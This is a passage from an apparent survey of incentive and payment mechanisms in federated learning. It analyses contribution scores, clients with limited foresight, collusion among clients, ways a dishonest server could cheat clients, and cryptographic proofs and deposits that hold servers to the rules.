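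The Fair-Private score averages how much value a client adds to the starting model on its own and how much the combined model loses without it. The server then scales the scores to add up to the model's total value. In the earlier example, client A's data were worth 60 alone, B's 40 and both together 80, so A's score is the average of 60 and 40, and B's is the average of 40 and 20. These scores, 50 and 30, are exactly the Shapley values. With more than two clients, the score only approximates the Shapley value because it leaves out groups of intermediate size. Each client also reports its own score and can inflate it.

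The Everybody-Else score avoids this by having each client report what the others are worth together. Suppose client A adds nothing, B adds 1 and C adds 2, so the combined model is worth 3. A reports 3 for the others, B reports 2 and C reports 1. A client's score is the sum of the other two clients' reports, divided by four.

| Client | Value it adds | Its score if all are honest | Its score if A reports 0 |
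|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

This score does not meet the condition that a client that adds nothing gets nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider that a small drawback, since real free riders seldom look like clients that add nothing. But the drawback grows with the number of clients. If nine clients' contributions simply add up, the formula gives a useless client 10.9% of the total, compared with an equal share of 11.1%. The published comparisons subtract the lowest score before measuring accuracy, which hides how close together the scores are.

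The last column shows that a client can still raise its own payment. A's report does not enter its own score, but it lowers everyone else's, so A's payment doubles when the server scales the scores back up to 3. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that clients can lower each other's scores, and suggest replacing the sum with a median or screening for odd reports. They also assume that clients train honestly and don't collude or register fake identities. Honest training is harder to assume when the test data is shared, because every client can then optimise its update for the test.

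Both scores ranked honest clients well. In tests with nine clients on four image datasets, their rank correlations with exact Shapley values were 0.83 to 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

In the detection test, one of nine clients trained on flipped labels, and the measure was how often it received the lowest score in ten runs, on CIFAR-10 and on images of skin lesions. Both new scores identified it more often than leave-one-out or cosine similarity did, and almost as often as a Shapley estimate that uses every update. Because there was only one attacker, the test could not show whether several clients could shield one another. The attacker was also trying to damage the model, not to raise its own score.

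Other schemes let the server see the summed updates of small groups. *SMTFL* (2025) adds up the updates of three clients, tests the result and gives all three the same score. An honest client grouped with a saboteur therefore gets a low score too, until the server moves it to another group. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi, Graell Amat and Pejó (2025) combined group tests with inferences from which clients took part in each round, and found that this worked better than either method alone. Smaller groups make the scores more precise but protect privacy less. If two clients in a group of three collude with the server, they can subtract their own updates from the sum to get the third client's exact update.

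## Clients with limited foresight

Most of the guarantees described so far assume that clients calculate their best option exactly. Yi, Niu and Wei (2025) point out in *Incentive Analysis for Agent Participation in Federated Learning* that this is seldom realistic, particularly on phones, where both the owner and the device have limits. Real clients are more likely to be boundedly rational, so they may overlook a profitable lie but may also fail to notice that honesty is in their interest.

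### Three simple rules

A client that reacts only to the last round compares its cost in that round with what its cost would have been if it alone had chosen differently. It switches if the alternative would have cost less, and otherwise keeps its current choice.

A client that imitates picks a neighbour at random and compares payoffs. Under the Fermi rule, which comes from statistical physics, it copies the neighbour with probability

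1 / (1 + e^(−β × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)))

where β sets how much payoffs matter. With β = 0.3, a client copies a neighbour that earned 5 more than it did 82% of the time, and one that earned 5 less 18% of the time. If β is close to zero, the choice is a coin toss.

A client can also drift towards whatever pays better. Suppose it cooperates with probability q, and that cooperating would bring it W_C and defecting W_D. In the next round,

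new q = q × W_C / W, where W = q × W_C + (1 − q) × W_D

If q starts at 0.4 and the payoffs are 3 and 2, q rises to 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.69. Economists call this replicator dynamics when q is the share of a population that cooperates. Imitation and drift can spread only behaviour that some client already shows, because if q is zero, it stays at zero.

### Joining on last round's result

Yi and colleagues used the look-back rule to study whether clients join at all. In each round, every client trains either with the others or alone, always on all its data, so nobody free-rides. A client stays away only because the shared model fits other clients' data better than its own. If k clients take part with n samples each, a client's cost is

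- together: a/(kn) + |its own mean − the participants' average mean|
- alone: a/n

where a is a constant that depends on the task and a client's mean is the centre of its data. The clients' means are evenly spaced.

After each round, the server announces k and the participants' average mean. An outsider joins if its own mean is less than a/n from that average. A participant leaves if its mean is more than (a/n)(1 − 1/k) away.

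One of the paper's illustrations has 20 clients with 100 samples each and a = 790, so a client training alone has a cost of 7.9. If neighbouring clients' means are 1 apart, 15 neighbouring clients form a stable group. The outermost members are 7 from the group's average, within their limit of 7.37, and the nearest outsiders are 8 away, too far to join.

Because all clients react at once, the group may never settle at 15. With 16 participants, the outermost two are 7.5 from the average, just over the limit of 7.41, so both leave. The average stays the same, and since 7.5 is within the limit of 7.9 that now applies to outsiders, both rejoin. The group alternates between 14 and 16 indefinitely.

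Yi and colleagues proved that, from any start with at least one participant, the group reaches a stable arrangement or comes within one client of it in a finite number of rounds. The proof assumes the even spacing and a stable size that is unique and odd. Under the same conditions, the stable size gives the lowest total cost.

If no client joins at the start, none ever will, because a client that joins alone still has a cost of 7.9. Two neighbours who joined together would each have a cost of 4.45, and if they were in the middle of the range, the rule would bring in 14 more clients in the next round. However, the model gives them no way to coordinate. *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023) addresses a similar problem. Its clients share an expectation of how much data the federation will attract, and an amount is an equilibrium if expecting it brings it about. The server can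 reach the largest equilibrium by paying only some of the clients.

### Copying neighbours when there is no server

Huynh, Vinh and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory*, studied the Fermi rule in a federation without a server. Their simulation, published in August 2026, places 2,500 clients on a 50-by-50 grid whose edges wrap around. Each client averages its model with those of its four neighbours. A cooperator shares what it has trained, while a defector trains for itself and sends back the parameters it received unchanged. Half the clients start as defectors, at random. A client's payoff from each neighbour is:

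| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Client cooperates | s × gain − 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Client defects | b × gain − 3.5 | 0 |

The gain is the improvement in the model. Training costs 3 and exchanging models costs 0.5. The factor s, which is above 1, rewards mutual sharing. The factor b, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the benefit that a defector keeps.

Early in training the gains are large and sharing is worthwhile, but the gains shrink as the models converge. Once the gain is zero, a lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns −14, less than its neighbours' −11. Two adjacent defectors earn −10.5 each, slightly more than the cooperators around them, and four in a square earn −7 each. Defection therefore benefits a cluster of clients but not a lone client, and it spreads from clusters as other clients imitate it. In the simulation without reputation, cooperation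 fell below 5%.

The remedy is a reputation multiplier for each client that starts at 1, rises by 0.1 when the client cooperates and falls by 0.1 when it defects, within a range of 0.5 to 1.5. It multiplies gains and divides losses, so a loss of 3.5 becomes 2.33 for the most reputable client and 7 for the least. With it, cooperation rose to nearly 100%. Average accuracy was about 82% and the variance in accuracy between clients was 0.002, compared with 70% and 0.40 without it.

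These figures come from a single set of parameters, and no theorem supports them. Huynh and colleagues did not vary the noise, the costs or the range of the multiplier, so it is unclear how weak reputation could be before defection returned. The result also depends heavily on what two defectors receive from each other. Their basic payoff is zero, which no multiplier can change, so the model adds a separate reputation term. The size of this term is unclear from the published settings. On a straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors, with reputations at their limits and no gains left, each cooperator earns −7.33 and each defector earns −7 plus three of these terms. The defectors therefore lose ground only if the term is a large enough penalty. The simulation also assumes that reputations are accurate, although a client can forge one with the help of a dishonest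 task publisher.

### When the server rewards, punishes or withholds

Earlier evolutionary games relied on a server to enforce discipline. Huynh and colleagues describe one by Yang and colleagues, in which the server adjusts rewards and punishments to keep many clients' behaviour stable. Another, by Xu and colleagues (not the team behind ACE), has three adapting parties: the server, the organisers and the collaborators. Huynh and colleagues object that both games depend on one central server and on everyone being able to see what happens.

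Some of this work is supported by proofs. In *Edge Association Strategies for Synthetic Data Empowered Hierarchical Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2025), clients choose among several servers by replicator dynamics. As long as every server starts with some clients, the split of clients across servers converges to a unique mix, whatever the initial split. But this result doesn't address whether clients train honestly.

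A server can also punish clients by withholding the finished model. *Nothing Wasted* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) models a server and several devices that complete many training tasks together. In each task, a device trains on all or part of its data, and the server returns the final model to everyone or to no one. In any single task, each side does better by defecting, because the device saves effort and the server avoids sending the model.

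Hu and colleagues have the server choose its probability of returning the model according to what everyone did in the previous task. They adapt a 2012 result on two-player games by Press and Dyson, and set the probabilities so that in the long run

server's payoff − its payoff under full cooperation = χ × (the same difference, summed over the devices)

where the server picks χ, which is at least 1. They simulated eight devices that drift towards whatever pays better. The devices ended up cooperating fully whether their initial probability of cooperating was 0.1 or 0.9. Under four other server strategies, including always returning the model and copying the device's last move, cooperation died out. Greed slowed the process: full cooperation took about 10 tasks with χ = 1 and about 50 with χ = 4.

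Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that cooperation tends to 1, but it applies the equation to single tasks when the equation holds only for long-run averages. As a result, a device that trains fully and is refused the model is better off than one that receives it, which contradicts the payoffs at the start of the paper. The evidence for the result therefore comes from the simulation.

The strategy would also be hard to run. It needs a probability for every combination of past actions, or 512 probabilities for eight devices and more than two billion for thirty. The server must know which devices held back, which Hu and colleagues describe as difficult to detect. When the server withholds the model, it also punishes the devices that trained fully.

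In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025), the server instead withholds the model from individual clients. Clients add noise to their updates for privacy, and the server gives more tokens to those that add less noise. A client must spend tokens to get each new version of the model. Tokens and old versions expire, so a client that adds too much noise eventually drops out.

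The server accepts each client's report of how much noise it added without checking it. Pagoti and colleagues argue that clients have no reason to lie, because no money is involved and extra noise makes the model worse. But clients want the model and buy it with tokens, so they may have a reason to lie even without money. The analysis also assumes that the model's value does not change when one client adds less noise, so a single liar would probably notice little harm from its own noise.

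Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, studied organisations with plenty of foresight, which train together every week or month and care about future rounds. In a single round, clients that value accuracy little relative to their computing costs free-ride. The others use all their data, except for at most one that uses part of it. Over repeated rounds, the threat of punishment can keep clients to a plan in which some free riders contribute and everyone's costs fall. In simulations, the best such plan cut the number of free riders by up to 99.3% and raised the amount of data used by up to 82.3%. The plan is a proven equilibrium, but it assumes that clients report their costs and updates truthfully and that the server can verify their contributions.

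### How firmly FACT holds a noisy client

FACT is a contest that gives a prize to the middle of three cost reports. A client does best by reporting truthfully if it believes its own cost is the median and calculates exactly. Bornstein and colleagues showed that a report at percentile F wins with probability 2F(1 − F). This curve is flat at its peak, so halving the size of a lie cuts the resulting loss in winning probability to a quarter.

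| Percentile the client reports | Chance of winning | Expected prize lost | How often a noisy client prefers this report to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.50 | 0 | – |
| 40th | 0.48 | 4% | 47% |
| 30th | 0.42 | 16% | 38% |
| 10th | 0.18 | 64% | 13% |

For the last column, the Fermi formula gives the probability that the client chooses the median over the other report. The noise is set so that, one time in twenty, the client would choose a report that can never win. Even a client that makes so few serious mistakes is almost indifferent between the truth and a small lie.

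The client would not learn better from experience, because telling a 0.50 chance from a 0.48 chance with reasonable confidence would require trying each report in about 5,000 contests, and FACT holds one contest per training run. The size of the lie at the 40th percentile depends on how much clients' costs vary. If costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10% of the median, the report understates the client's cost by 2.5%. If the standard deviation is 50%, the understatement is 13%.

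The incentive to use the right amount of data is almost as weak. In the CIFAR-10 example, using 2,500 images instead of 3,125 raises a client's loss before any prize by 2.5%, from 0.00064 to 0.000656. Because the curve is flat, an accomplice would also have to offer a client only 4% of its expected prize to get it to report the 40th percentile.

### Coalitions

None of the studies of myopic, imitating or drifting clients lets them coordinate. Each client in the participation game considers only whether to switch by itself, each client on the grid copies one neighbour, and the argument for unequal devices in *Nothing Wasted* holds everyone else's behaviour fixed.

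In *Model-sharing Games* (2020), Donahue and Kleinberg look for arrangements that no group of clients would leave to train by itself. If all clients have the same amount of data, the only such arrangement is for everyone to train together when that amount is small, and for everyone to train alone when it is large. These groups decide whom to train with but do not misreport anything.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, define the "price of cooperation" as the net effect of coalitions on welfare, so that a server can discourage harmful coalitions without punishing useful ones. They tested their framework in stylised simulations and on Fashion-MNIST. They also found that a small change in penalties can set off a chain of departures from the federation, so harsher fines against coalitions are risky. Their separate measure of how easily clients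 can game the scoring covers only one client acting alone.

Clients who imitate whatever pays can spread a profitable misreport. None of the simulations includes such a misreport, but the shared script that defeats peer prediction shows what would happen. In the earlier example, script readers earn more than other clients once they exceed about 27% of the population. Under replicator dynamics, a group that starts at 20% shrinks to 15%, 8% and 2% over the next three rounds, while a group that starts at 36% grows to 47%, 68% and 93%. One party with enough fake identities could push the share past the threshold, after which imitation would spread the script among the other clients. Those clients would need the script to copy it, but script readers have an incentive to share it because their pay rises with their number.

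A similar process can occur in FACT without any coalition. If clients can see the winning reports and copy them, the reports will bunch together until they carry no information about costs.

Foresight makes deliberate collusion easier to sustain. Zhang, Ma and Chen rely on the folk theorem, which holds that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible arrangement, including a collusive one, that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. In the ring of 16 clients that overstate their costs under FACT, each client uses 781 images instead of 3,125. A member that secretly returns to 3,125 images lowers its loss by 0.00072 in that run. If the others notice and abandon the ring for good, its loss in every later run is about 0.00012 higher than if the ring had lasted. It keeps to the agreement if it values each run at least 85% as much as the one before. Myopic clients would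 break such a ring at once, but hospitals that expect to train together every month might not.

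## How a dishonest server can cheat clients, alone or with accomplices

A dishonest server can cheat more easily than colluding clients can, because it sees everything clients send and they see very little. Designers often assume that the server is honest. Sun and colleagues assume that the broker running their privacy auction is fully trustworthy, and call this standard in mechanism design. Their auction works with secure aggregation, which hides clients' updates but does not stop a broker that sees every bid from cheating.

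### What the server can do and what a client sees

When the server combines the updates, it can omit or replace one, perhaps to pull the model towards a favoured client's data. If sixteen clients have equal weight, a client that sees the model move against its update cannot tell whether the server dropped that update or the other fifteen outweighed it. With only two clients, each can calculate what update the other would have had to send to produce the average, but cannot tell whether the other sent it.

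The server can also invent clients. Their updates reduce the weight of real clients' updates in the average, and the server keeps their rewards. Hospitals that have signed a contract together would notice an unfamiliar participant, but a phone owner knows at most how many others supposedly took part. Invented clients also weaken secure aggregation, as colluding clients do, because the server knows their updates and can subtract them from the sum.

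A server can lower a client's score even more easily. Xu and colleagues note that a server may score clients by their models' accuracy on validation data without telling them their scores. A client then learns its score only through its pay. Even if the server reveals the score, the client usually cannot check it.

A server can calculate every score correctly and still cheat by choosing a test set that favors certain clients. If it tests a digit classifier mostly on zeros and ones, clients with many zeros and ones score well. The server can also cheat with random test sets. Commey and colleagues test updates on 200 private examples. On a random set of that size, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time typically varies by about two percentage points. A server that draws twenty such sets and keeps the one on which a client does worst lowers that client's measured accuracy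 by about four points on average.

Publishing the test set in advance would let clients check some of the scores, but also let them optimise their updates against it. The server can also influence scores through its choice of rule for combining updates. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) examines how this choice systematically shifts scores even when every client is honest.

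The server's remaining chances to cheat come when it pays clients. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol for paying clients through a blockchain, describes three of them. The server can announce the correct rewards to clients and then record a different list that omits some of their contributions. It can refuse to record any rewards, or it can record them and never send the money. If the record is public, a client can compare it with the announcement, and it can notice a missing payment on its own.

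Liang and colleagues assume that clients leave after one missing reward. If the server pays after each of 50 rounds, such a client loses at most one fiftieth of its pay, but if the server pays only at the end, the client can lose all of it. Even with payment every round, the server has little to lose except its reputation by withholding the last reward if it needs no more training.

Courts and reputation can deal with a server that openly refuses to pay. They are much less useful when the server drops updates, invents clients, gives unfairly low scores or picks a convenient test set, because a client has no evidence to show anyone.

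### Cheating with an innocent explanation

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, give a precise test for this kind of cheating. They consider an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. A departure from the promised rules is safe if, for each bidder, some set of reports from the other bidders would have led the promised rules to produce the messages and result that the bidder sees. A mechanism is credible if the auctioneer cannot profit, on average, from any safe departure.

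The earlier auction, in which clients A, B, C and D have costs of 2, 3, 5 and 9, fails this test. The server should hire A and B at 5 each, the lowest losing bid. Instead, it can tell A that the lowest losing bid was 2.01 and tell B that it was 3.01. Neither client can rule out what it was told, and the server pays 5.02 in total instead of 10. A and B would notice the difference if they compared their pay, but the server could avoid this by paying both 3.01.

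The obvious repair is to pay each winner its own bid. The server then has no other client's bid to misstate, but clients have a reason to bid above their costs. Akbarpour and Li proved that this conflict is general for a seller who wants as much revenue as possible from a single item and charges only the winner. Such an auction can have any two of these properties, but not all three:

- Each bidder sends a single message, without knowing what the others have done.
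- Honest bidding is best whatever the others do.
- The auctioneer has no profitable safe departure.

The truthful federated auctions with sealed bids give up the last of these.

A server with more time could lower the price step by step. Clients stay in while the price covers their costs, and cannot return once they leave. D leaves at 9 and C at 5, so the server hires A and B at about 5 each. It could pretend that C was still competing and keep lowering the price, but it doesn't know how low B will go, and below 3 it would lose B for good. Akbarpour and Li proved that a seller who raises the price has no incentive to cheat in the equivalent way, because it would risk losing bidders, as long as it has set the best minimum price beforehand. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in their *Supplement to "Credible Auctions"*, extend this to a seller with several items, which corresponds to a server that hires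 several clients.

Paying winners their own bids stops being credible if the operator has private information about what it can afford. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two buyers, each of whom values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. The seller's cost is either 0 or 0.7, and only the seller knows which. A seller with a cost of 0 should invite bids of 1 or 5/3. If the first buyer bids 5/3, the seller can pretend to the second buyer that its cost is 0.7 and demand 2. The second buyer agrees half the time, and otherwise the seller can still accept the first buyer's 5/3. The seller receives 1.83 on average, compared with 1.67 if it is honest.

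Federated servers nearly always have private information of this kind, such as their budget or what the model is worth to them. A server that already has one cheap offer could tell the next client that its budget is very small. Banchio and colleagues show that publicly announcing either the price limit or a deadline for all bids prevents this. If the auctioneer colludes with a bidder before the announcement, an auction that pays winners their own bids may fail, but the auction with a rising price withstands the collusion.

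Sealing the bids cryptographically does not prevent cheating if the operator relays them between buyers. In an example from *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023), buyers A and B send sealed bids to the auctioneer, which forwards each bid to the other buyer. After learning A's bid, the auctioneer can send B a sealed bid from an invented buyer C, and B cannot tell that the auctioneer has departed from the promised auction. If the buyers broadcast their sealed bids publicly, the auctioneer can no longer show them different lists of bids.

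### Applying the test to federated payments

Federated-learning researchers do not appear to have adopted this test, although it is easy to apply to their payment rules. In the Shapley example, client A's score is 50, client B's is 30 and the joint model is worth 80. The server can tell A that its score is 45 and B that its score is 25. Both will believe that the scores add up to 80, so A will conclude that B scored 35 and B will conclude that A scored 55. The server keeps the missing 10, so a fair division rule does not protect clients if each sees only its own share.

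Any payment that depends on other clients' reports has the same weakness. In Zhang and colleagues' VCG-style scheme, each client's payment to the server depends on everyone's reports, so the server can raise a client's bill by misstating the others' reports. Peer prediction is also vulnerable. In the earlier example, an honest client earns an average of 0.18 per task when its partner is honest and nothing when its partner answers randomly. The server can therefore pay an honest client nothing on average by secretly pairing it with an invented client that sends random answers, and the honest client will assume its partner was lazy.

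Commey and colleagues' server could secretly fail three of every four good updates. It would then pay an average of 2.50 per good update instead of 10, and honest clients, whose costs are 2, would still make a small profit. A client that failed this often would probably become suspicious, but it could hardly notice if the server failed one good update in twenty. The server could also use the updates it had rejected, since clients cannot see which ones went into the average.

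Rewarding clients with a model is only partly safer. A client can test the model it receives on its own data. However, the accuracy that Karimireddy and colleagues promise cannot exceed what all clients' combined data would support, so a server that returns a slightly worse model can claim that the other clients gathered too little data. Karimireddy and colleagues also note that a server can degrade a model in a controlled way by adding noise, and their scheme relies on this to threaten free riders.

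### FACT with fifteen clients

Suppose 15 clients pay equal fees in FACT, which gives a prize to the client with the middle cost report in each group of three. Each of the five winners receives 3/15 of the other 14 clients' fees, or 2.8 fees. The prizes add up to 14 fees, so the server keeps one.

The server also keeps the penalties clients pay, which the algorithm never returns. If the server sets its parameter α to 1, the penalty equals the fee, so the server takes in the equivalent of 30 fees, pays out 14 and keeps 16. As α approaches zero, the server keeps almost the entire gain from training together. Clients would still do no worse than if they had trained alone, and no rule requires the server to return what it collects. Bornstein and colleagues present it as an advantage that the server pays nothing from its own pocket.

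The server can take much more by cheating. It sees all the cost reports and forms the groups, so it can invent a client whose reported cost falls between those of two real clients. The table includes fees but not penalties. The invented clients' fees are recorded but not actually paid.

| What the server does | Real clients | Fees collected | Prizes paid to real clients | Server keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
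| Follows the rules | 15 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Replaces one client with an invented winner | 14 | 14 | 11.2 | 2.8 |
| Puts an invented winner in every group | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Tells every client that it lost | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The attack in the last row works without invented clients. Two clients in three lose an honest contest, so every client told that it lost could have lost by chance. With one contest per training run, a client would have to lose eight times in a row before the probability of this happening in honest contests fell below 5%. FACT is therefore not credible if the server tells each client its result privately.

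Clients could catch this server after one run by comparing results, because five of the fifteen should have won. They would not have to reveal their costs, so FACT's assumption that clients know nothing about one another's costs could still hold. But a server that invented the winner of every group could name five winners. If the ten real clients could identify one another among the fifteen names, they would find that none of them had won, which happens by chance only once in 3,003 honest contests with interchangeable clients.

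Invented clients also break FACT's guarantee that no client does worse than by training alone. In the CIFAR-10 example, each client uses 3,125 images. If the server claims to have 15 clients but only ten are real, it charges each real client for the benefit of 46,875 images when the ten supply only 31,250. As a result, each one's loss is about 1.7% higher than if it had trained alone.

### Who should receive the fines

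A server that keeps fines and the rewards it withholds from rejected updates earns more when it finds fault. For example, Commey and colleagues' server gains 10 in withheld rewards each time it rejects a good update.

Economists encountered this problem in the theory of teams. Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that if a team always divides its whole output among its members, it generally cannot give all of them a full incentive to work. An outsider can solve this by collecting a penalty whenever the team falls short. Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal objected in 1984 that the outsider then profits from failure and could bribe a member to cause it.

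Suppose a server pays four clients 25 each if their model reaches a target accuracy, and nothing if it misses. A model that just misses is still worth 80 to the server, which keeps it. The server can offer one client 40 to send a useless update. That client earns 15 more than it would have by working, the server is left with 40, and the other three clients get nothing. A server that runs the accuracy test doesn't need an accomplice, because it can report a figure just below the target.

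Sharing the fines among the clients, as both Dorner and colleagues and Chakarov and colleagues do, removes this motive, but it does not help if the server can invent a client. Suppose one of ten clients is invented under Dorner and colleagues' rule, which fines distance from the average update. The server waits for the nine real updates and enters their average as the tenth. This equals the overall average, so the invented client pays no fine and collects a ninth of everyone else's, earning as much each round as a typical client pays in fines. Honest clients, who should break even on average, each lose a ninth of their fine. Nobody has distorted an update, and the invented client looks like the best-behaved member of the group. The server can raise its income further by choosing a harsher fine.

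Destroying the fines would remove the reason to find fault with clients. But honest clients with unusual data would pay fines and get nothing back, which would give them more reason not to take part. The fines could instead go to a party that cannot influence the scores, if clients can be sure it is not working with the server.

### Tasks made to measure for an accomplice

In many federated markets, several servers, often called task publishers, hire from the same pool of clients and share their ratings of them. An accomplice can secretly send its data to one of these servers, which then builds up the accomplice's reputation with tasks designed around that data. Each rating accurately describes the accomplice's work on the task, so checking the calculations would not expose the scheme. *Collusion-Resistant and Reliable Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* addresses this form of collusion.

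The proposed remedy treats a client as a suspected accomplice if one server's rating of it exceeds the other servers' average by more than a threshold. A server with suspected accomplices then gets a reliability score:

reliability = α₁ × S + α₂ × (1 − F)

The weights α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. S is one minus the average rating the server gave the suspects, and F measures how often it worked with them. (The paper says a larger S is a sign of dishonesty, but the formula only makes sense if it is a sign of honesty.) Ratings from a server with a low score count for less, or not at all. Each client also gets a "reputation reliability" based on the scores of the servers that rated it, and servers can refuse clients whose reliability is too low.

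A weakness in the definition of F is that a server can lower F by adding accomplices. F is the average, over the suspects, of each one's share of the server's dealings, so it is 1 if the server works only with one accomplice and 0.2 if it works only with five, equally often. With equal weights and average ratings of 0.9, going from one accomplice to five raises the server's reliability from 0.05 to 0.45.

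The main simulation had ten servers, two of them dishonest, that recruited from 50 clients. Five clients were accomplices, 15 were honest but had only three classes of data, and 30 had data from every class. The accomplices had a reputation of 0.75 under an earlier method that treats all servers as honest, and 0.49 under the new method. Their reputation reliability was 0.57, lower than the honest clients'. When the reputation threshold was too low to exclude anyone, refusing clients with a reputation reliability below 0.59 still removed the accomplices and made the model more accurate. A server would have to know where to set this reliability cutoff. The accomplices were easier to spot when more servers were dishonest. With five dishonest servers, their reputation reliability fell to 0.39, compared with 0.80 for honest clients with limited data.

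Another test added the scheme to FMore, an auction that chooses clients by the resources they offer and the pay they ask for. Five of the 20 clients had fewer than 1,000 images from three classes but claimed 3,000 images from ten. Ordinary reputation scores kept these clients out when they acted alone, but not when a server had inflated their reputations. The new scheme did better in both cases.

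The paper's main result is an accuracy on MNIST 6.31% higher than the state of the art. It does not link this figure to any of the six experiments it describes, and it calls the figure test accuracy in some places and training accuracy in others. A separate experiment better shows the harm poor-quality clients can do. As their number rose from none to 30, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 84.4% on MNIST and from 80.5% to 49.6% on CIFAR-10.

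The remedy works only if most servers are honest. Suppose ten servers rate an accomplice, with honest servers giving it 0.5 and dishonest ones 0.9. The gap between a dishonest server's rating and the average of the other nine is 0.36 if two servers are dishonest, 0.22 if five are, and 0.09 if eight are.

The check also flags only ratings that are too high, so dishonest servers can safely give unfairly low ones. If five dishonest servers rate a good client at 0.1 and five honest servers rate it at 0.9, each honest server shows a gap of 0.44 and comes under suspicion, while the dishonest ones do not. An honest server with a specialised task can also come under suspicion if a client with rare data does much better on that task than on the other servers' tasks.

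The paper acknowledges that relying on a trusted authority limits where the scheme can operate, and suggests that servers and clients could jointly keep the records on a blockchain. That would prevent the authority from altering ratings, but the records would still not show whether a server had built a task around one client's data.

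## Proofs and deposits that hold the server to the rules

Clients need a way to check the server's work to catch it dropping updates, falsifying scores or withholding pay. Cryptography lets the server prove that it combined the updates, scored the clients and paid them correctly, without revealing anyone's update. The server can also put down a deposit that it loses if it breaks the rules.

### Commitments and proofs

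Suppose a server receives ten updates and announces their sum. It can prove that the sum is right in four steps:

1. The parties agree on the computation and write it as a list of equations, known as a circuit, that the inputs and the result must satisfy.
2. Each client publishes a commitment to its update. This is a string that reveals nothing about the update but fixes it, because nobody can find a different update that fits the same string.
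3. The server does the calculation and produces a proof that it knows updates that fit the commitments and satisfy the equations.
4. Anyone can run a checking program on the commitments, the result and the proof.

If the sum is wrong, the server has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes. A zero-knowledge proof is one that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

Requiring the server to commit to its test examples before any updates arrive also prevents it from drawing twenty test sets and keeping the one on which a client does worst.

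Some proof systems also need a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs. martFL and SettleFL, both described below, use this kind of proof system, so someone other than the server has to run the setup.

### Proving the sum

*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the server proves in every round that it added up the updates correctly. Clients commit to their updates using Pedersen commitments. The commitment to a number w is g^w × h^s, where g and h are public and s is a random number that the client picks. Multiplying the commitments to 3 and 5 gives g^3 h^s₁ × g^5 h^s₂ = g^8 h^(s₁+s₂), which is a commitment to 8. Anyone can therefore compute a commitment to the sum from the individual commitments, without knowing the numbers being added.

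Each client commits to every parameter of its update, signs the commitments, and sends them to the server with the update and the random numbers used in the commitments. The server adds up the updates and proves that the commitments match the updates it added, that the result is their sum, and that every signature comes from the right client. A server that omits, replaces or inserts an update cannot prove all three.

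In the basic version, clients check the proof themselves. In another, miners (the computers that maintain a blockchain) check it and record a hash of the committed sum. Clients look up this record before the next round. Miners see only commitments, so they learn nothing about the model.

The proofs did not affect the model's accuracy, but they were slow. For ResNet50, an image classifier with 23.5 million parameters, the server took about 55 minutes to produce a proof, and checking it took about half as long. Clients needed 10 to 20 minutes to commit to an update for ResNet18, which is half the size. Training on phones takes at least 500 rounds, so producing the proofs for a model the size of ResNet50 would take at least 19 days. Miners can check the proofs instead of clients, but clients then have to wait until the record is final, which takes about 15 minutes on Ethereum and an hour on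 Bitcoin. Hospitals that run one round a day could accept such delays.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2024) designed a scheme for weaker devices in *Malicious-Resistant Non-Interactive Verifiable Aggregation for Federated Learning*. It resists a malicious server without extra exchanges of messages, and they tested it on a small single-board computer.

The zkFL protocol also lets the server prove the right sum and send out a different model, because the sum is one of the hidden inputs and no step makes clients check that the model they receive is the one in the proof. The server could fix this by revealing the total of the random numbers, so that clients could recompute the commitment from the model. A client with all the signed commitments could then check the sum by multiplying them, without any proof. The proof is therefore useful mainly for miners, who must not see the model.

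Whoever checks the proof also needs every client's commitments, which take up nearly a gigabyte per client for ResNet50. Wang and colleagues leave this traffic out of their communication estimates.

### Proving the weights that set the pay

zkFL proves a plain sum and does not deal with pay. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *martFL*, connect the two. Their server is a buyer that pays clients in proportion to the weight of their updates in the average. It uses a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when set conditions are met. A round has five steps:

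1. Clients commit to their updates. The buyer compares each one with a reference update under encryption, so it learns only a similarity score.
2. The buyer chooses clients and weights, records the weights in the smart contract, and deposits the clients' pay plus a penalty.
3. The chosen clients send their updates, and the buyer combines them and publishes the new model.
4. A random process that neither side controls picks a fixed number of the model's parameters. The buyer proves that each of them equals its old value plus the weighted sum of the updates.
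5. If the proof passes, the contract pays the clients and returns the penalty deposit. If it fails, the clients also receive the penalty.

Because the buyer proves only a sample of the parameters, the work required for the proof does not depend on the size of the model. Leaving out a client changes nearly every parameter, so even a small sample reveals the omission. Changes to fewer parameters can go undetected. The network that Li and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 has about 930,000 parameters, of which 850 are in the last layer. A sample of 100 parameters would miss a change confined to that layer 91% of the time.

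Running the contract is cheap, but it costs more than Li and colleagues state. They put each call at less than a quarter of a cent, but they confuse gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation, with wei, the smallest unit of its currency. At February 2026 prices, the most expensive call they list would cost about 3 cents. Their list omits the call that checks the proof, and that call costs more as the sample grows.

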